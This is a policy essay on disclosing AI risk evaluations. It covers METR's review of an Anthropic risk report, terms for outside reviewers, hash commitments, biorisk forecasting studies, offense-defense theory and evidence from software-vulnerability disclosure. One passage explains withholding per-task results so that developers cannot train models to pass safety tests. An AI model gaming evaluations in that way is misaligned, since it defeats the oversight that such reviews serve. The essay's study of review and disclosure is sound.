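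The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Even if all 16 had answered "Unlikely", the survey would not have ruled out a chance of nearly 50%.

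Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and concluded that the published statement was inaccurate. METR also pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results toward reassurance, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

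Readers of the public report could have criticised the survey's size, but only someone with access to the correspondence could have discovered the missing answer. This is good evidence for graded disclosure, because METR corrected a public claim without Anthropic having to publish its employees' replies.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the original report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It says it would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. A one-line statement that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would have been true but misleading. METR avoids this by separately rating whether it agrees with a claim, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the company has explained its evidence clearly.

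These reviews arrived too late to affect the model's release. METR began the official review in early March and published it on 8 May, months after Opus 4.6 became available (METR, 2026). It released one version that reviewed the report as received and another that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original version, and readers can compare the two to see what the review changed.

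METR did not review the Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which need different expertise. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reviewed Anthropic's reporting on those risks in 2026, but such reviews are not yet routine. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later that year, it let outsiders examine the model for some other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks.

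### Who reviews, and on whose terms

A reviewer who sees a company's confidential information may need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic checked METR's review of the section on automated research before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could disclose any removals, but Anthropic removed nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR was always free to say that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

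SecureBio has published stricter rules for its own assessments of AI models. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Companies sometimes pay its costs, but it discloses these payments and never accepts terms that depend on the results. Where possible, it publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote a favourable sentence out of context.

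It also withholds the results for each task from the developers and gives them only overall scores, since a company that knew which tasks its model had failed could train the model to pass them. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares the model's performance on those with its performance on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the other tasks had leaked.

These rules deal with interference in a single assessment, but they do less about the longer-term problem that a company chooses which reviewers to invite back. A reviewer known for harsh public criticism may wait a long time for an answer to its next request for access, and other reviewers will notice. Government institutes depend less on company money, but they answer to politicians and often want the companies' cooperation too.

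A company could let a separate body appoint the reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its policy, as Zvi quotes it, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review.

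For the August report, Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to look for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The model had access to internal documents, messages and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic included this criticism in the report and called it fair, but still left the incident out. A company's own product is not an independent reviewer, even if its review is candid. But the criticism is useful because a developer that wants to protect a detail often removes the whole event.

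The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it revised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Anthropic had overlooked the gap, and its February report did not consider these platforms, so a reviewer with the unredacted text would have found nothing about them. To catch the mistake, an outsider would have needed to inspect the systems or question the staff who ran them.

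### Who is left out

The Forum's trusted networks include other AI developers, key vendors, government agencies and "trusted members of the research community". A rival company may therefore qualify more easily than an academic who has criticised the industry. Scientists in countries without close ties to the leading AI companies may not qualify at all, even though a biological attack could begin or spread there.

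Leaving people out is unfair and can also make the checking worse. Other laboratories corrected the first account of the toxin whose sequence scientists withheld in 2013. If the organisers of the Active Site trial had shared its notebooks only with people who already knew the study well, the original explanation of the participants' failures might have survived.

A company could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for access, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company. This would cost money and take time. Vetting works best against unskilled attackers, whom secrecy already hinders most, and a patient attacker with a respectable job might still gain access.

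Another option is to use more reviewers and show each of them only part of the material. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and lets it divide the unredacted review among several outside reviewers. A biologist could then check the biological evidence without seeing the company's security arrangements. If attackers benefit from putting scattered facts together, as Lewis and colleagues argue, splitting the material also limits what they could learn from one leak.

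But reviewers need to put facts together too. Suppose a company argues in its report that a model is safe because it gives poor laboratory advice and because filters would block that advice anyway. If one reviewer doubts only the first claim and another doubts only the second, each could approve the report by relying on the claim they trust, even though their combined doubts would undermine it. A company that divides a review therefore needs at least one outside reviewer to read the whole report.

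### Sealing a finding

A developer can also use a cryptographic commitment to keep information private now and prove later that it had the information at the time. This works like leaving a sealed envelope with a notary.

The commitment relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same string. The developer publishes the string, or hash, and keeps the text private. When the developer releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

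A short finding needs more protection than a hash alone, because people can guess it. If the maker of the safe adviser published the hash of "Beginners fail at the second bolt", a burglar could hash the same sentence for each bolt and see which hash matched. The maker should therefore add a long random number to the sentence before hashing it. The burglar would then have to guess the number as well, which is infeasible if the number is long enough. The maker reveals the number together with the sentence.

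This could help with graded disclosure in several ways. A developer could publish the hash of its full report next to the redacted version. Each outside reviewer could then check that they had received the same text as the others, and a court or regulator could confirm years later that nobody had edited it. A developer could also commit to its pass mark for a dangerous capability evaluation before running the test, without revealing the mark. And a group that had identified the binding barrier could show afterwards that it had known, which might reduce the temptation to publish early for the credit.

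But a hash proves only that the text existed and hasn't changed. It doesn't show that the finding is true, and defenders can't use the finding until the developer releases the text, which it might refuse to do if the text turned out to be embarrassing.

A dishonest forecaster could use commitments to fake a record of good predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions about next year's models have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster could commit to all of them under different names, then open only the one that turned out to be completely right. To prevent this, a registry would have to verify each forecaster's identity, allow each forecaster one commitment per question, and publish the name of anyone who failed to open theirs by the agreed date.

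## Does publication improve forecasts?

Publishing test results and technical barriers to misuse could improve forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, forecasts of how much harm will follow, and decisions about safeguards. Improving one may not improve the others. A forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still badly misjudge the chance of an attack, and a government could ignore an excellent forecast. There is good evidence that publication corrects beliefs about what models can already do, and weaker evidence that it helps people predict what models will do next. Forecasts of harm change when results come out, but nobody can tell yet whether they become more accurate. There is hardly any public evidence on whether publication improves decisions about safeguards.

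Much of the evidence comes from two surveys about AI and biology, which seem to conflict. In 2025 a published test score showed that experts had underestimated AI models, while in 2026 published results from the Active Site trial showed that experts had overestimated how much such models help beginners in a laboratory.

### The test score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%.

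The institute then described 13 abilities that AI models might show in tests in early 2026, and asked how each would change the risk estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. If models could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the initial estimate. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

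Most respondents didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that researchers tested for this ability because the experts had linked it to so much extra risk. They found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models could probably also give strong long answers to questions about creating biological threats, another ability on the list.

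Of the 46 experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, so they probably misjudged AI rather than biology. But nobody had compared models with the virologist teams when they answered, so the episode mostly shows how wrong experts can be without such a result. Once the comparison was public, anyone who read it could see that models would not need until 2030 to match the teams.

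The mistake should have affected their risk estimates too. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if models match the team, she can't consistently give models more than a 20% chance of matching it, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If she then learns that models have matched the team, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%.

### The trial results

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's 2026 study. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted how many beginners would complete its three core laboratory tasks, with and without AI. The table shows the median forecasts.

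| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn it. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups finished in the same order more than 75% of the time.

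The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on how much they imply AI helps. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it makes success twice as likely. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, pooled the data and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks. Dividing one median by another is crude, and the interval around their estimate includes both groups' ratios. But the ratio matters more than the success rates to a developer with a threshold for uplift, and the virologists may have been the best forecasters of that ratio in the study.

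Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

### Why a high score can mislead

The two surveys are compatible, because the virology test measures only how good a model's advice is when an expert describes the problem. Forecasting misuse also requires knowing whether a beginner can get that advice and what obstacles remain once they have it.

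Suppose the maker of the electronic safe adviser publishes only that its device gives correct advice on 90% of test questions, while the best printed manual gives it on 45%. If only a third of burglars can describe a lock well enough to get the device's best answer, and the rest do no better than they would with the manual, burglars will receive correct advice 60% of the time (⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 45%). That is a third more often than with the manual, whereas a reader of the published figures might expect it to be twice as often. If most burglars also lack the dexterity to follow the advice, there will be few extra break-ins.

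Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A forecaster who had seen only the models' test scores would have had little reason to expect either result.

Beginners do much better with AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can raise people with limited training to expert level or above. The paper acknowledges in its impact statement that publishing this creates an attention hazard, but argues that withholding it would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards. Readers would probably expect too much misuse if they saw this study without the Active Site trial, and might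 expect too little if they saw only the trial.

Publishing a technical barrier improves forecasts only if the barrier is correctly identified. Better models could raise the success rate quite quickly if bad advice caused many of the failures, as Rodriguez and colleagues argue for one task, but would raise it slowly or not at all if the main problem was poor manual skill. Both explanations fit the 5.2% success rate, but they imply very different forecasts for 2027.

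### How well people forecast capabilities

Forecasters have a longer record of predicting how AI models will do on tests, and they have mostly underestimated the results. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. The superforecasters' success with the Active Site trial may therefore not be typical.

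The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier paper in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three standard tests. It also gives newer forecasts from a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

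A reader objected in the comments that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The best single model's score therefore rose from one to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose from three to five. The experts were still too pessimistic about the question they answered, but what AI models could do collectively had grown less than the top score.

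The panel did somewhat better with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. At the time, the best model's time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

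On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That one update accounted for most of the growth predicted for the year, with more than seven months left. The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, more than three and a half years later, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. Some respondents may have answered before 8 May and might have given earlier dates after seeing the result.

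Published scores show how well models perform today. They have done less to correct the tendency to underestimate progress, which experts still showed in late 2025 despite several years of public evidence against it. But because the results are public, a careful forecaster can learn to raise her predictions for written tests and be more cautious when predicting what people will do with AI. She couldn't learn this if companies published only the forecasts or only the successes.

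A better test of whether publication helps would compare people who had seen the results with similar people who hadn't. The institute could give half of a panel the latest published results and the other half only older ones, then score both halves' forecasts of the following year's test results. None of the institute's studies described here did this.

### Forecasts of harm

Better capability forecasts don't necessarily bring agreement about harm. In the first survey about the Active Site trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The institute defined such an outbreak as one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and counted accidents as well as attacks.

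Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 forecasters who scored highest on 12 questions the trial had answered, and even they disagreed about the outbreak risk. Their median estimate was 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. After seeing the results, six lowered their estimates, eight made no change and one went up, which brought the median down to 0.10%.

It will take a very long time to find out who is right. Suppose the true risk is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of a year without an outbreak is then either 99.7% or 98.5%, so a quiet year favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.012. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour it by ten to one. A single outbreak would favour the higher figure by five to one.

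People's statements about how they would react to evidence may be a poor guide to how they do react. The median expert in the 2025 survey said that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if models matched the team on the virology test. Models had done so by April of that year, and Active Site didn't approach the institute about the second survey until August, yet the median estimate in that survey was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the institute asked a different mix of people a slightly different question, and some of them may have been counting on new safeguards.

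The second survey also included a question about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. The estimated risk rises more slowly than the beginners' success rate.

One explanation is that beginners account for only part of the risk. If 0.2 percentage points come from sources their skill doesn't affect, such as laboratory accidents and trained specialists, and the remaining 0.1 points rise in proportion to their success, then a fivefold increase in their success gives a risk of 0.2 + 5 × 0.1, or 0.7%. A tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how a fivefold uplift in a laboratory could produce much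 less than five times the harm.

The real result changed forecasters' risk estimates less than the hypothetical one had. Beginners with AI succeeded about a fifth as often as the median forecaster had predicted, but the median risk estimate fell by only a third. Even that fall is uncertain, because Parry and colleagues give the first survey's median as either 0.3% or 0.2%, depending on whether they count only the people who also took the later survey. The choice of sample can therefore change the median as much as the trial did.

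Forecasts of some harms are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Within a few years, forecasters will have a track record on this question. But losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the same growth rate would bring them to about $27 billion in 2026, so a result near that figure would be little evidence of how much AI contributed.

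In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If no such event happens, nobody will be able to score these forecasts until 2050.

### Agreement and accuracy

Forecasts of outbreak risk covered a notably narrower range in the repeat survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the trial results helped build consensus. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people who learn they are outliers may move towards the middle whether or not the middle is right. Twelve of the original 77 respondents had also dropped out, which could have narrowed the range without anyone changing their mind.

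Forecasters can agree closely on a best guess even when the result is hard to predict. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, the success rate falls within that range only if exactly five people succeed, which would happen less than a fifth of the time even if each participant had a 7% chance. A reader who mistook the range of forecasts for the likely range of results would therefore be wrong most of the time.

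The forecasters could also all be wrong for the same reason. They had all just learned the same 5.2% result, from a trial that used mid-2025 models and had nine successes in total. Their median forecast for 2030, after several more generations of models, was still only 11%. That could be right if manual skill remains the main obstacle, but it looks low if the main obstacle was bad advice, which better models can correct. The wide disagreement before the trial at least let readers see how uncertain the forecasts were.

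### Decisions

Such forecasts could help a government choose between safeguards even if it distrusts the exact numbers. In the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models closed and made them hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Although this is expert opinion rather than a measurement of how well the safeguards work, it suggests where governments might start.

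Small changes in a forecast can change spending decisions. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a yearly risk of 0.3% means an expected loss of $3 billion a year, while 0.2% means $2 billion. A programme that could prevent the outbreak for $2.5 billion a year would be worth buying on the first estimate but not on the second. But the forecasters' disagreement matters far more than this revision. The 0.005% and 1% estimates imply expected yearly losses of $50 million and $10 billion, so a government's choice of which forecasters to believe would determine most decisions, regardless of the trial results.

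The clearest example in these studies of a forecast changing what somebody did is a decision about what to research. Experts said that matching a team of virologists would be an alarming sign, so researchers tested whether models could do it and got a useful result. Neither study shows that a company or government changed its safeguards because of the forecasts.

Forecasters have also used companies' threshold decisions to predict what governments will do. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous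 threshold. Others expected a restriction later because they thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those who had predicted early intervention were right that a government would soon step in. But Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count as a restriction on an initial release, and the institute left the question open.

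## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

A warning that helps a hospital prepare can also help an attacker choose a weapon, so publication could improve forecasts and still make people less safe. In computer security, disclosure often favours defenders, because a software company can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers. Disclosure looks less favourable to defenders in biology, because an attacker can use a detailed account of what stops beginners, while most people who build biological defences need to know only that the danger is growing. Nobody has measured how much publishing AI thresholds or barriers helps either side, so these conclusions rely on theory, studies of software flaws and a few recent events.

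### What attackers gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing risky research reduces misuse and when it increases it, by comparing how much publication helps attackers and defenders. The paper leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight, so a publication that increases misuse might still be worthwhile.

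How much publication helps attackers depends largely on what they would have learned anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing it from one another. Researchers often argue that their own paper changes nothing because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if ten groups each publish in the expectation that the others will, they jointly cause the outcome they use as an excuse. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule works less well when the rest of the field ignores it. For example, the student who withheld his copy of GPT-2 protected nobody once a group at Brown University had released its own.

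To benefit from a publication, attackers also have to notice it, understand it, and have the other skills and resources their project requires. Sometimes they can use defensive knowledge, since an account of how a detection system works also helps people avoid it.

Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a fact but not to discover it. If a person has a chance u of being able to use a fact once he knows it, and a chance d of discovering it without help, publication raises his chance of both knowing and using it by u × (1 − d). The figures below are invented.

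| | Could use the fact (u) | Would discover it anyway (d) | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Trained biologist | 60% | 10% | 54 points |
| Weapons specialist | 95% | 90% | 9.5 points |

AI models can change both the novice's chance of learning the fact without publication and his chance of using it. If a model raises his chance of using the fact to 30%, publication adds 30 percentage points to his chance of success rather than 5. If he could also get the fact from the model, publication adds nothing. A developer therefore has the most reason to withhold its description of a barrier when its model refuses to identify the barrier but helps freely with everything else.

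Who benefits from a publication also depends on its form. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what is published. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but valuable if it shows defenders which of many hidden weaknesses matters. Beyond that, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how cheaply it can be distributed.

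Software flaws do well on nearly all of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He wrote that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the finding, although doing so is normal in computer security, the field he came from.

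Publication favors attackers most in the case of nuclear weapons, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without making either country safer.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits people's habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which works because people trust a familiar voice. That trust is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake voices would help only if somebody ran it on ordinary calls, which would bring surveillance and false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security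 in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

They were writing about AI methods and models, but their factors also apply to reports about what models can do. Publishing a threshold or test result mostly serves as a warning. Attackers can use a published barrier to decide where to focus their effort, while defenders benefit only if they can strengthen it.

### When secrecy works

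The legal scholar Peter Swire had considered the same problem for security in general. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a mailing list of security researchers, he contrasts the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he tries to explain when each is right. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary of his argument, software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers improve the code when they learn of them, whereas an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it put its land mines.

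One factor in the model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) mentions surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a great deal, because people who don't know that someone is listening learn very little from making another phone call.

What an AI developer can hope to keep secret depends partly on how quickly attackers learn from their attempts. Someone trying to get around a model's safety filter can send hundreds of requests and learn from every refusal, so hiding how the filter works delays them only briefly. Keeping laboratory barriers secret works for longer, because each failed attempt is slow and may teach an attacker little.

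Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, analyzes separately from security reasons. The distinction matters for AI developers because most of the redactions METR checked protected the company rather than the public, according to Anthropic's own labels.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how much defenders have to achieve for publication to be worthwhile. It is only an illustration, and nobody has good estimates for the numbers that go into it. Suppose a disclosure raises the number of attempts by a fraction a, and lets defenders cut the success rate of each attempt by a fraction b. Expected harm falls if

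(1 + a) × (1 − b) < 1, or equivalently b > a/(1 + a)

If 100 people a year would attempt an attack, each with a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is two a year. A 20% rise brings the attempts to 120. Defenders then have to reduce the success rate to about 1.67%, a cut of about 17%, to bring the expected number back to two.

| Rise in attempts (a) | Cut in success rate needed to break even (b) |
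|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

The rule leaves out the help that attackers get from the disclosure itself, so it can make publication look safer than it is. Under the rule, defenders can offset even a doubling of attempts by halving the success rate. But if attempts rise by only 20% and the information also makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed, expected harm grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8, before defenders do anything. Defenders would then need to cut the success rate by 44% to bring expected harm back to its original level.

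Timing also matters, because attackers can read a report on the day it appears, whereas defenders may need months or years to act on it. Suppose attempts rise by 20% immediately and defenders later cut the success rate by 30%, which is well above the break-even point. If the defence takes six months to build, its benefit doesn't make up for the extra harm in those months until about 13 months after publication. If it takes five years to build, publication causes net harm for more than 11 years. This assumes that the rise in attempts never fades, which is probably too pessimistic.

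The rule also treats all attempts as equally dangerous. Publicity may mostly attract incompetent people, as the discussion of GPT-2 on public forums seemed to. In that case, 20% more attempts would add less than 20% to the harm. But a disclosure might also lead a competent attacker to switch to a more destructive weapon without changing the number of attempts.

### Evidence from software flaws

Researchers have measured some of these quantities for software. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) separates how disclosure affects attackers' tendency to exploit a flaw from how it affects companies' tendency to fix it.

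The evidence on software companies is fairly favourable to disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a company 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones. They also responded faster when CERT/CC was involved, perhaps because it had good contacts and added useful analysis. A later version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also found that disclosure speeds up patches.

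Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering, interprets the data differently. It plots how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and presents the curve as evidence against the popular belief that public pressure makes companies patch flaws faster. The plot alone can't show whether that belief is wrong, because people may publish different kinds of flaws from those they report privately. But the disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 29-day figure.

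Disclosure speeds up attackers too. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the clients' systems, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. A later study by the same researchers, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure again made attacks spread faster and further, and it increased the risk of a first attack. Their 2016 summary of the findings, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, says that full disclosure leads to attacks, but that the attacks end sooner.

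Whether this is good depends on the kind of harm. If attackers would hit 100 systems ten times each without disclosure, and 105 systems nine times each with it, disclosure reduces the total from 1,000 attacks to 945. That is an improvement if each attack only wastes an engineer's afternoon. But if one attack is enough to steal a company's customer records, disclosure has produced five more victims. The clients had a security company to help them, so people without one may have fared worse.

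*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the first year's exploits come in the first three months. Much of the damage therefore depends on how many users have a patch by then, which is one reason researchers usually tell the software's maker before publishing a flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model how long this head start should last, since its length affects how quickly the maker produces a patch and how good the patch is.

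The effects on attacks in the 2011 study are small and go in both directions. The case for disclosure should be strongest in software. If defenders don't gain a clear advantage from disclosure there, publishing the barriers to biological misuse needs a better justification than an analogy with software.

### Why people can't install a patch

A company can fix a flaw in its software within weeks of learning about it, but no one can fix a vulnerability in the human body that quickly. Scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, after decades of work. When a vaccine is possible, somebody has to develop, test and manufacture it, and then millions of people have to agree to take it.

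Governments can strengthen some defences if they have warning. They can look for unusual genetic material in sewage, keep laboratories ready to identify a new pathogen, and improve forensic methods for determining whether an outbreak was deliberate. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center covers these measures and calls for a "warm start" in preparing for biological threats. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* favours defences that work against many pathogens, such as disinfecting indoor air and surfaces. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends investing in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures that use AI.

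Almost none of these defences depend on knowing which laboratory step beginners fail at. An air purifier, for example, works the same whichever step the attacker found difficult. The people who fund and build these defences need to know how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. They can learn this from thresholds, test results and a general description of the barriers.

A few defenders need more detail. AI developers have to know which kinds of advice their filters should block, and DNA suppliers have to know which orders their screening software misses. There are few enough of both that researchers can tell them privately. DNA suppliers are the closest equivalent in biology to a software company that can fix a flaw before it is made public. The researchers who found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening arranged repairs before they published.

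### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on sale. It described the programme as a step towards "giving defenders a durable advantage". HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare.

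Defenders used the time to find and fix flaws in their software. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary on a commercial blog, relays results Anthropic published on 22 May. The model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that it estimated were of high or critical severity. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed that 90.6% were real. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and Cloudflare found about 2,000 in its own systems.

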